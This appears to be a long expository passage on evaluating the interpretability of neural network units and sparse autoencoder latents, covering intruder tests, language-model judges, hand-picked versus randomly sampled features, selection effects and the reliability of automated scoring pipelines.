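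$$\text{II}(u)\;\propto\;\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\text{sim}(x_j,x_k).$$

They tried three measures of similarity. One compared the average colours of two images, and another checked whether they had the same category label. The third, called LPIPS, compared the activations that the images produced in a network trained to classify images.

To see whether LPIPS matched human judgment, the researchers had a program use it to take the two-choice test, picking the new photograph most similar to any of the references. In the early layers of ResNet-50, the program's choices agreed moderately well with people's (area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance). Agreement was worse in later layers, where people would expect to find objects and other abstract features, so the researchers did most of their further work on an early layer.

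Klindt and colleagues found that directions obtained by clustering a layer's activations scored higher than single units. This is partly expected, because a cluster groups images with similar activations, and such images often look alike. The gap also appeared in untrained networks, so it isn't by itself evidence of anything the network learned.

Like a grid of top-activating images, the index gives no information about the rest of the dataset. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later presented another automated score for vision units and reported that it correlated well with existing human measurements.

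### Four examples and an intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the intruder task to test SAE latents, with a language model as the judge. They objected to scoring descriptions because the result depends on the prompt and settings used to write the description, and because the method assumes that an interpretable latent has a meaning that fits into a short phrase. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell examples that activate it from those that don't.

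They tested SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model with 135 million parameters. On each token, these SAEs keep the 32 largest latent activations and set the rest to zero. A trial has four steps:

1. A program picks one of the ten deciles of the latent's activations at random and draws four examples from it, each 32 tokens long.
2. It adds an intruder, an example that activates other latents but not this one.
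3. It marks the activating tokens in the four examples and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. The judge reads the five examples as a numbered list and gives the number of the intruder.

Guessing is right 20% of the time. The score is the accuracy averaged over deciles:

$$\text{intruder score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\text{accuracy in decile }d .$$

As with detection, strong activations alone aren't enough for a high score. If a judge found every intruder in the top two deciles and guessed in the other eight, the score would be only

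$$\frac{2\times 1+8\times 0.2}{10}=0.36 .$$

The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents without seeing which decile the examples came from. They found 65% of the intruders on average, and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Scores for individual latents are rough because the researchers did only 10 to 20 trials for most of them. With ten trials and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

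Unlike the participants in the vision studies, these judges had designed the test. They couldn't see the answers, so they couldn't favour an interpretation they liked, but they knew how the intruders had been made.

### Strong and weak activations

Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one. Even for the weakest activations, however, it was well above chance, and for the latents with the highest overall scores it stayed above 75% in the low deciles. These results are more encouraging for weak activations than the vision results were for moderately activating images. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose drew all four activating examples from the same decile, whereas participants in the vision studies had to apply what they learned from the strongest images to weaker ones.

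A variant of the task comes closer to that comparison by using five examples that all activate the latent, one of which (the intruder) comes from a different decile of activation strength. If the latent only marks whether a property is present, examples from different deciles should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance, or 20%. If it measures the degree of something, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter whether the intruder activates the latent more or less strongly than the other examples.

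Neither prediction held. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy reached 51% when four examples came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom. In the reverse case, with one strong example among four weak ones, it fell to around 13%, below chance. The judge may have mistaken one of the vaguer examples for the intruder because the strong example showed the theme most clearly. That would resemble the "taxis" result, in which people recognized a theme and rejected a real member of the topic. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to a single meaning.

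### How far the judges agree

Paulo and Belrose also computed other scores for the same 56 latents. The table shows how each correlates with the intruder scores from people and from a language model.

| Score | Correlation with people's intruder scores | Correlation with the language model's intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder, language model | 0.84 | – |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
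| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.51 |

With 56 latents, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.90. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the other four models tested had correlations of 0.77 to 0.83, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, reached only 0.64 and found 27% of the intruders, so a weak judge can make latents look uninterpretable. Two people's scores on a set of 40 latents correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

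People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that Claude doesn't rely on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But both could still rely on the same shortcut. Agreement is also easier to achieve here than in the earlier comparison of detection and fuzzing with human ratings, because people and Claude did exactly the same task.

Example embedding, the researchers' second method, is embedding scoring with activating examples in place of the description, which brings it close to the index of Klindt and colleagues. For a new activating example $q$, a program computes how much more similar it is to a set of activating examples $E^+$ than to a set of non-activating ones $E^-$:

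$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q,e)-\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q,e)\Big),$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely the lists of numbers for two texts point in the same direction and $N$ is the number of examples in each set. The program does the reverse for a new non-activating example. With an embedding model of only 22 million parameters, the method is fast, but it compares whole texts and probably makes little use of the marks around the activating tokens. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this makes latents look less interpretable than they are.

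### The choice of intruder

An intruder score avoids the explainer's errors because it doesn't require a description. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", nobody has to choose between a description that is too broad and one that is too narrow. But the score doesn't show what the latent means. A high score indicates that the examples go together, but someone who wants to search for the feature or predict when it fires still has to describe what the examples share, and may get it wrong.

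The judge also has to notice the resemblance, which is much easier for some latents than others. Suppose one latent fires only on the word "because", and another fires at the end of any sentence that makes an excuse. For "because", the judge sees the same marked word four times and a different word in the intruder, and doesn't need to read the rest. For excuses, the marked words differ every time, and the judge has to recognize an excuse from 32 tokens of text. The excuse latent could be just as consistent and still score lower. Paulo and Belrose show the judge full excerpts instead of single words, which makes it possible to recognize the excuse latent, but one-word latents are still easier to recognize. An SAE with many one-word latents may therefore seem more interpretable than one with more abstract latents.

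The intruder can make the test too easy. Paulo and Belrose require the intruder to activate other latents, much as Chang and colleagues required theirs to be probable in another topic. But these SAEs keep up to 32 latents active on every token, so almost any text meets this condition, and most intruders will be about something unrelated.

Suppose a latent fires on symptoms that a doctor's note rules out, as in "no fever" or "denies chest pain". All four activating examples are clinical notes. If the intruder is a football report, the judge can find it by subject alone. If the intruder is a clinical note about a patient who *does* have a fever, the judge has to notice the denials. If it notices them in a fraction $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

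$$k+\frac{1-k}{5},$$

which is 0.60 for $k=0.5$. Now compare a second latent that fires in some clinical notes and not in others, with no pattern that anyone could find:

| Latent | Intruder from unrelated text | Intruder from another clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms ruled out | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Clinical notes, no further pattern | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If 1% of the possible intruders are clinical notes, the expected scores are 0.996 and 0.992. A test with 100 trials couldn't distinguish these latents, even though one has a precise meaning and the other doesn't. A low score is more informative, because a competent judge who can't find even an unrelated intruder probably saw no common theme in the other examples. People found only 65% of the intruders on average, so many latents evidently fail even the easy version.

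Harder intruders, such as texts that activate similar latents, would help, but they would also make SAEs harder to compare. An SAE with many closely related latents would have harder intruders than one with few, so it would score lower, for the same reason Chang and colleagues suspected with the correlated topic model.

Colin and colleagues avoid the problem by not using an intruder. Participants study images that activate an SAE latent in a vision model, then click where they expect it to fire in a new image. The median scores for the six models tested ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50. When participants instead described latents in words and rated their own confidence, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score, so feeling that one understands a feature is a poor substitute for being tested on it. The clicks also have to be scored against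 something, in this case a heatmap that only estimates which parts of the image drive the latent. Scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method left the models in broadly the same order.

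## Does scoring every latent end the hand-picking of features?

A researcher can inspect a few hundred features by eye, and her readers see only the few she publishes. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million latents costs $200, and at their rate for detection scoring with Llama, scoring them all would add about $5,900. Labour is therefore no longer a good reason to examine only some of an SAE's latents. A paper can now show the distribution of scores across the whole SAE, including the bad ones, instead of just a few selected features.

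For that purpose a random sample does nearly as well. If a share $p$ of the latents would pass some test, and researchers draw $n$ of them at random, the share that passes in the sample has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is at most 5 percentage points for $n=100$. The size of the SAE hardly matters, so 100 random latents are enough to estimate the share to within about 10 points, whether the SAE has 4,000 latents or 34 million.

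Researchers now use random samples of latents even for secondary questions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) compares a standard SAE with a variant in a blinded evaluation of 100 randomly sampled latents, scored from 1 ("No discernible pattern") to 5 ("Clear pattern with no deviating examples"). The scores did not differ significantly, but the evaluation could have missed a small difference. If scores vary by about a point from latent to latent, even 100 latents from each SAE would reveal only an average gap of about 0.3 points or more.

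### Showcases beside samples

Two Anthropic papers on SAEs each present some hand-picked latents alongside a sample of others, and make it fairly clear which are which. Bricken and colleagues present their four hand-picked latents as an "existence proof". The four respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The researchers picked them because a program can recognize each kind of text from its characters, which makes it possible to check a latent on millions of tokens. No such program exists for text about fantasy games, for example.

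Even so, the hand-picked latents did not all score well. The correlation between a latent's activations and the program's output was about 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 figure mostly to the program, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, although these have their own latent.

To assess the other latents, the researchers had one of their own, Adam Jermyn, score a sample of latents and neurons blind. They divided each one's activation range into 11 equal intervals, which Jermyn scored separately so that none could do well on its strongest examples alone. The rubric covered how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effect on the model's output. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that Jermyn could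 not form a hypothesis. Across 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

The only judge had helped to build the SAE. He knew what latents and neurons tend to look like, so he may sometimes have guessed which features were latents. Intervals from the same feature are also not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 412. These problems could not easily produce a gap between 12 and 0, but the absolute scores depend on how one person applied the rubric. An automated test in the same paper found a weaker contrast. Claude read a description of each feature and judged which tokens the feature should make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% of the time for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

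Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, moved from a one-layer model to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They also began with four examples, including a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure. They chose the four for their straightforward interpretations and wrote that these were "not intended to be a representative example". Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of these latents fitted its description, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest activations fitted very well and the weaker ones less well.

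The broader check in *Scaling Monosemanticity* used 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. With Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and scorer, the latents had significantly higher simulation scores on average. They also did better on the 0-to-3 scale, and the researchers found the same when they inspected another 50 of each themselves. Because the researchers drew both groups at random, hand-picking can't explain the difference. Most of the paper, however, is about latents that they went looking for.

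### Latents that never reach the test

A random sample represents only the latents it was drawn from. Bricken and colleagues excluded 11% of the 4,096 latents in their main SAE: 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

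Excluding dead latents is reasonable because they have no activating examples to judge and contribute nothing when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. But the percentage of interpretable latents then refers only to the working ones. If 70% of the working latents in the largest SAE were interpretable, that would be about 25% of all its latents.

Whether a latent appears dead or merely rare also depends on the text used to test it. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text. With 256-token excerpts, 15% of the latents never fired. That share fell to 5% with 1,024-token excerpts, the length used in the SAE's training, and to 1% with 256-token excerpts from the Pile, which is closer to the training data. So a latent in the same SAE could count as dead in one study and be available for sampling in another.

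A frequency screen can also drop latents by chance. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a probability of about $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$ of never firing in a sample of that size, if its activations are independent. Such latents probably represent obscure things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that chemical elements mentioned often in the training data nearly always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not, and that larger SAEs covered rarer concepts. A frequency screen is therefore likely to remove the latents for unusual subjects first, and someone looking for signs of a rare but dangerous behaviour may want those latents.

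### Where the bar is set

After the screening, someone has to decide what score a latent needs to count as interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) report this decision in unusual detail in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They sampled 150 latents, all between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, from an SAE trained on one layer of Boltz-1, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Nine failed a check on how densely or sparsely they fired, which left 141.

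Jedryszek and Crook gave each latent an intruder test, with stretches of protein as the examples and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Each latent had 24 to 54 trials, with a median of 42. They call a latent interpretable if the judge found at least half of the intruders. Their code also records whether the judge did significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing, which is a weaker criterion.

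| Criterion | Correct answers needed in 42 trials | Latents that passed | Share of the 141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than guessing ($p<0.05$) | 14 | 61 | 43% |
| Accuracy of at least 0.5 | 21 | 17 | 12% |

Both results are correct, and a paper could have reported either in its abstract. If the judge had been at chance on every latent, about seven at most would have passed the weaker test, so most of the 61 probably have some pattern the judge could use. But a judge who misses two out of three intruders hasn't understood the latent very well. Jedryszek and Crook used the stricter bar throughout and say they fixed it in advance.

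A strict bar can also reject a latent when other evidence supports its description. Latent 329, described as firing where a protein holds a zinc atom, failed with an accuracy of 0.42. Jedryszek and Crook found support for that description when they compared the latent's activations with a database of known binding sites. With about 40 trials, a score like this has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a second test could easily have put the latent over the bar.

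The sample of 141 also comes from a frequency band that the researchers chose after an earlier design gave a null result. They disclose this in an appendix, under a heading that admits the band "was not our first design". The study's main question was whether stable latents, the ones that reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start, are more likely to be interpretable. The researchers first compared the most and least stable latents at matched frequencies and found no difference, but that comparison fell among frequently firing latents, almost none of which are clearly interpretable. They moved to the lower-frequency band after a separate analysis, which used labelled concepts instead of a language model, indicated that stability helped most there. In the final sample, 9 of the 17 latents above the stability threshold (53%) passed the intruder test, compared with 12%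 overall.

They advise reading the stability results as "coming from a band chosen with knowledge of where stability helps". If they had not reported the earlier attempt, readers would have seen only a random sample and a fourfold improvement. The latents within the band were still drawn at random, so the share that passed (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 18%) is a fair estimate for latents in that band, but not for the whole SAE.

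The researchers also devised a rival filter after noticing in the judge's results that latents which fire mostly on a single type of amino acid tended to pass. It selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17 that had passed, more than the stability filter caught. Because they found the pattern and tested the filter on the same 141 latents, they call the comparison exploratory and ask for tests on latents not used in it.

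### The best of a thousand

Figures and case studies usually show latents with high scores. Each score comes from a limited number of test items, so choosing the highest-scoring latents selects for chance as well as quality.

Suppose that 1,000 latents all have a true accuracy of 0.75 and a scorer tests each on 50 items. The number of correct answers, $X$, averages 37.5, with a standard deviation of about 3. The chance that a particular latent gets 46 or more is

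$$P(X\ge 46)=\sum_{k=46}^{50}\binom{50}{k}(0.75)^k(0.25)^{50-k}\approx 0.0021 .$$

This is tiny for one latent, but with 1,000 of them the chance that at least one reaches 46 is

$$1-(1-0.0021)^{1000}\approx 0.88 .$$

The best latent would therefore typically score about 46 out of 50, or 0.92, although it is no better than any other. The ten best would average about 0.90. A figure showing those ten would look impressive, but with a different draw of test items it would show ten other latents.

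Retesting the selected latents on new items would reveal the problem. With 50 new items each, the ten latents' average score would fall to about 0.75, give or take 0.02. This takes very little compute compared with scoring all 1,000 latents. Retesting a single latent is less conclusive, because its new score could easily be 0.69 or 0.81.

Real latents differ from one another, so a high score is usually part luck and part merit. If true accuracies vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a test of 50 items adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.06, the best guess for a latent that scored 0.92 is

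$$0.75+\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2+0.06^2}\,(0.92-0.75)\approx 0.87 .$$

Testing each feature on more items reduces the error. Le and colleagues also chose their face neuron for its test score, but they used 37,000 images, so luck could add very little to that score. Automated tests of SAE latents often use fewer than 100 items, partly because researchers spread their budget over so many latents. Testing that many also makes it more likely that some latent will score high by luck.

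In the Boltz-1 study, a latent on which the judge is only guessing would pass the 0.5 threshold less than once in 1,000 tests. But with 42 trials, a latent with a true accuracy of 0.40 would pass about 12% of the time. Some of the 17 latents that passed may therefore have a true accuracy below 0.5, and their average score is probably somewhat too high.

Jedryszek and Crook went back to the selected latents and turned each of the 17 descriptions into a prediction about where in a protein the latent should fire, which they checked against databases and computed structures. All 17 were right about the type of amino acid, which is unsurprising because the explainer had seen it marked in the examples. Of the 16 whose claims about context they could test, 11 were supported. When they left out the proteins the explainer had seen, no verdict changed. Some of the checks had little data, so the failures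 don't all refute the descriptions, but they show that a latent can pass the intruder test and still have a doubtful description.

Selection by score can also happen inside a pipeline. Paulo and colleagues point out that cheap scoring makes it easy to filter out bad descriptions. This is sensible, but anyone who keeps only the descriptions that score above 0.9 and then reports the average of those same scores will overstate how good the descriptions are.

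### One feature or a whole dictionary

Showcases are defensible when a claim needs only one example. If a paper claims that an SAE *can* contain a latent for errors in computer code, a single well-tested latent proves it, however many others the researchers looked through. But no number of chosen examples can show that *most* latents have a clear meaning. Templeton and colleagues write that their four examples are only meant to show that interpretable features exist.

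The code latent from *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows how much testing one case can take. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, the researchers tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and it fired again. To check whether it was a latent for typing errors, they put "rihgt" into an ordinary English sentence, and it did not fire. It did fire on correctly spelled code with other faults, such as dividing by zero. People who guess "successive even numbers" in Wason's task never run tests like these that could prove their guess wrong.

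The researchers also changed the latent's value. Forcing it high on correct code made the model produce an error message, and forcing it well below zero on faulty code made the model give the output that the correct program would have produced. Lucky selection can hardly explain so many consistent results, because the researchers gathered most of the evidence after choosing the latent. They say they have not shown that it covers every kind of error in code.

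Automation makes such latents much easier to find. The researchers typically gave the model a prompt about a subject and listed the latents that fired most strongly. They often added prompts on other subjects to rule out latents that fire on everything. They write that automatic descriptions made all their search methods much more effective, because they could see at a glance what each latent might represent. Researchers before 2015 chose their examples from the units they had time to look at. With a searchable list, a researcher can choose from millions, so finding a striking latent for almost any subject is less surprising and weaker evidence about the rest of the SAE.

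Examples of how a model uses its latents can also be hand-picked. For a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latents with the largest effect on the answer included ones for Bryant, Los Angeles and California, as if the model were working through the steps. The researchers call this "a somewhat cherry-picked example" and report that for some other prompts the same method found mainly latents tied to the input or output, without interesting intermediate steps. They don't say how many prompts it worked for, so the example shows that such steps can be found but not how often.

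A search can measure prevalence if the researchers fix the list of targets beforehand and count the failures. Templeton and colleagues did this for the boroughs of London. For each borough, they took the five latents that fired most strongly on its name, had Claude 3 Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether the descriptions identified that borough specifically. In their largest SAE, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, although the model could list every borough when asked.

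## How far does the choice of examples still decide the result?

Sampling latents at random protects against picking only those that are easy to interpret, but someone still has to choose the texts for each latent. An explainer typically reads a few dozen of the short excerpts on which the latent fires. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that sentences from a different source can suggest a completely different meaning.

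### One neuron, several themes

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and researchers treated each number as the activation of a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear theme and had no reason to doubt it.

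To see how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random and took the ten sentences that most activated each one in a given collection. They used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. They did the same for random directions, and drew some sets of ten sentences at random for comparison. Two annotators looked for a property shared by at least three sentences in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

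| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues had reported the same for image networks, but without blind annotators or a baseline.

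Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. The 25 sets cover all four collections together, so if the annotators saw each neuron in every collection, the average comes from only about six neurons. The researchers also didn't compare two samples from the same collection, which would have shown how many patterns turn up even when the source stays the same.

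"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives three causes for the illusion. The first is that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. The strength ranges of the top ten activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases, so a top-activating sentence in one collection might have been unremarkable in another.

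The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the neighbours of the most extreme sentence in any direction tend to rank near the top too. The top sentences were about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours more often in sets with a pattern than in sets without one. The third cause is the annotators, who differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

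A few unusual sentences also appeared among the top activations of many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons, and the most outlying 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations in that dataset. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most outlying 10%, so these sentences were not the main cause.

Some directions did keep their meaning. In 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In about 2% of pairs, this held in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The annotators could not have told these directions from the others using their lists of ten sentences.

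Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead uses one dataset, the Pile, which combines many smaller, varied collections. It reports that each set of top-activating examples came from at least two of these collections, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

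### The top of the range

If the explainer is given only the strongest examples, it misses most of what a latent does, even when the dataset is well mixed. When a latent fires in $n$ texts and the explainer gets the top $k$, it gets $k/n$ of them. With 40 examples of a latent that fires in 10,000 texts, that is 0.4%. Searching ten times as much text would lower this to about 0.04%, so more data makes the top-activating examples less representative.

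Language models have the same difficulty with such examples as people do, because the examples lack the information that would correct a narrow description. Paulo and colleagues measured the effect on more than 500 latents. They showed the explainer 40 examples of each latent, taken from the strongest activations, at random from all activating texts, or in equal numbers from each decile of activation strength. They then tested every description on activating texts from all ten deciles.

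Descriptions based only on top examples had lower fuzzing and detection scores on average. They were better at rejecting texts that don't activate the latent, but missed more of the texts that do, especially in the weaker deciles. Random and decile sampling gave very similar results. The averages hide large differences in both directions, as two of the paper's examples show.

| Latent | Examples shown | Gist of the description | Fuzzing | Detection |
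|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Top | Something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | Food, leftovers, eating and serving | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The wider sample showed that the first latent responds to the letters "buff" at least as much as to the idea of a buffer. For the second latent, it added so many weak and varied examples that the explainer no longer identified the food theme. Sampling across the range is therefore a better default, but it doesn't reliably give a better description of a particular latent. Scoring takes little compute, so a pipeline could write both descriptions and compare their scores.

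That comparison works only if the test also covers the whole range. A pipeline that takes both its examples and its test items from the top of that range could have favoured the narrow description of "buffer" without ever testing it on "Buffy".

### The texts that don't activate the latent

Random negatives can hide the opposite error, as they did when "the word 'stop'" was too broad a description for a latent that fires only after "don't" or "won't". If a fraction $h$ of the negatives contains the word, a scorer that applies this description literally gets

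$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(1+(1-h)\big)=1-\frac{h}{2}.$$

If one random text in 1,000 contains "stop", the expected score is 0.9995, and a test with 100 negatives will usually include no such text. If half the negatives contain it, the score falls to 0.75.

Paulo and colleagues expect this problem to grow with the size of SAEs, because larger ones have rarer and more specific latents. They propose harder negatives, taken from texts that activate similar latents, but don't measure how far scores would fall with them. The drop would also depend on how similar the chosen latents were, so tests in two studies that both use "hard" negatives could still differ greatly in difficulty.

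### Scoring the same latents again

If scores depend on these choices, two papers may report different scores because of their pipelines and not their SAEs. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by scoring the same latents repeatedly and changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual one about 50 times as large. They aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment.

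| What changed | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile; C4 (cleaned web text); Wikipedia; code from GitHub |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten texts from the 100 that most activate the latent |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash; GPT-4o-mini |
| Paraphrase | The original description and three rewordings |
| SAE architecture | Three types of SAE |

Each corpus had 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of the purity measure from *FADE*.

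The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between latents and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same latent. If every latent gets the same score each time, the ICC is 1. If repeated scores of one latent vary as much as scores of different latents, it is about 0, and estimates can fall slightly below that. If latents differ by a standard deviation of 0.10 and repeated scores of one latent also vary by 0.10, it is 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and those of at least 0.75 good.

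| ICC (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across corpora | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Across draws | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Across explainers | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Across paraphrases | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

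Rewording a description had little effect on simulation and detection scores, and detection scores were also fairly stable across the two explainers. Changing the texts had a much larger effect. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed.

Scores can vary widely even when the description barely changes. For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote almost the same description in all five draws, usually "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Only the texts differed much between draws, so checking that an explainer gives consistent descriptions would not reveal this instability.

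Low ICCs can also come from a test that is too coarse. Detection used ten activating and ten random texts per latent, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores across latents was only 0.05 to 0.06. A test this short can hardly rank latents with such similar scores, although it might still separate very good descriptions from useless ones.

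### What differed between the draws?

The researchers also divided the variance in scores among the five things they changed. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% to the draw and less than 7% to the architecture in the main text, but 50% and 2% in an appendix table. Pipeline choices together outweighed architecture for every score on both models. The shares in the table add up to about 100% but leave out differences between latents, so they show the relative sizes of the five effects, not their shares of the total variation in scores.

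The share attributed to the draw is hard to interpret, because the calculation assumes that a draw raises or lowers the scores of all latents together. Independent random draws shouldn't do this, since some latents would get easy texts and others hard ones. Over 239 latents, these differences would nearly cancel out and leave the average uncertain by only about 0.02, but the actual averages varied far more.

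| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The two models have entirely different latents, yet the draws also rank in the same order on both, which chance selection of texts can't explain. Something about each draw was probably the same for all latents, perhaps the order in which the scorer read the stronger and weaker examples. If so, the 50% and 59% figures overstate how much the random choice of examples matters in other pipelines, but a detail nobody intended to test could still move an average simulation score from 0.52 to below zero.

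The shared shift also lowers the ICC across draws, because it makes each latent's scores differ from draw to draw. It can't explain all the instability, though, because shifting every latent by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged, and the rankings changed.

### Ten best latents, drawn twice

Researchers often use scores to choose a few latents for closer study or for steering a model, so van der Ben and colleagues checked whether the ten highest-scoring latents stayed the same. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one of them, which gives the Jaccard overlap $J$. For two random lists of $k$ latents out of $N$, this is about

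$$J_{\text{chance}}=\frac{k}{2N-k},$$

or 0.02 for ten latents out of 239. The reported figure, called the lift, is $J/J_{\text{chance}}$, so a lift of 1 means that the lists overlap no more than random ones.

Across draws, simulation had a lift of 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. Two random lists of ten would share 0.4 latents on average, so most pairs of simulation lists probably shared none. Detection did little better, with lifts of 2.09 and 0.99. Fuzzing had the highest lifts, 6.19 and 4.52, but its lists on Pythia still shared only about two latents out of ten. When only the wording of the description changed, detection had a lift of 43, or about nine shared latents.

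The list can change even when scores are stable overall. Detection had an ICC of 0.75 across explainers on Pythia, but a lift of only 2.56, which corresponds to about one shared latent. This lift is very uncertain because two explainers give only one pair of lists to compare. It is still plausible, because detection scores come in steps of 0.05 and many latents may tie for the last places on the list.

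The instability of the simulation lists is also unsurprising, given how little text went into each score. The paper defines simulation as a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per text. If the scorer followed the prompt, each score in the draw experiment may be a correlation over about ten texts. When the true correlation is near zero, such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.3, which is as large as the spread of scores among the latents. The ten highest-scoring latents would then have made the list largely by luck.

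### Noise or specialization?

If a latent scores differently on Wikipedia and on code, its scores may be unreliable, or it may respond to different things in each corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a Pythia latent that the explainer linked to bacteria on the Pile, to diseases on Wikipedia and to computer viruses on GitHub. Each description predicted activations fairly well in its own corpus, with simulation scores from 0.69 to 0.88. The latent probably represents infection in a broad sense, and each corpus shows one part of that meaning.

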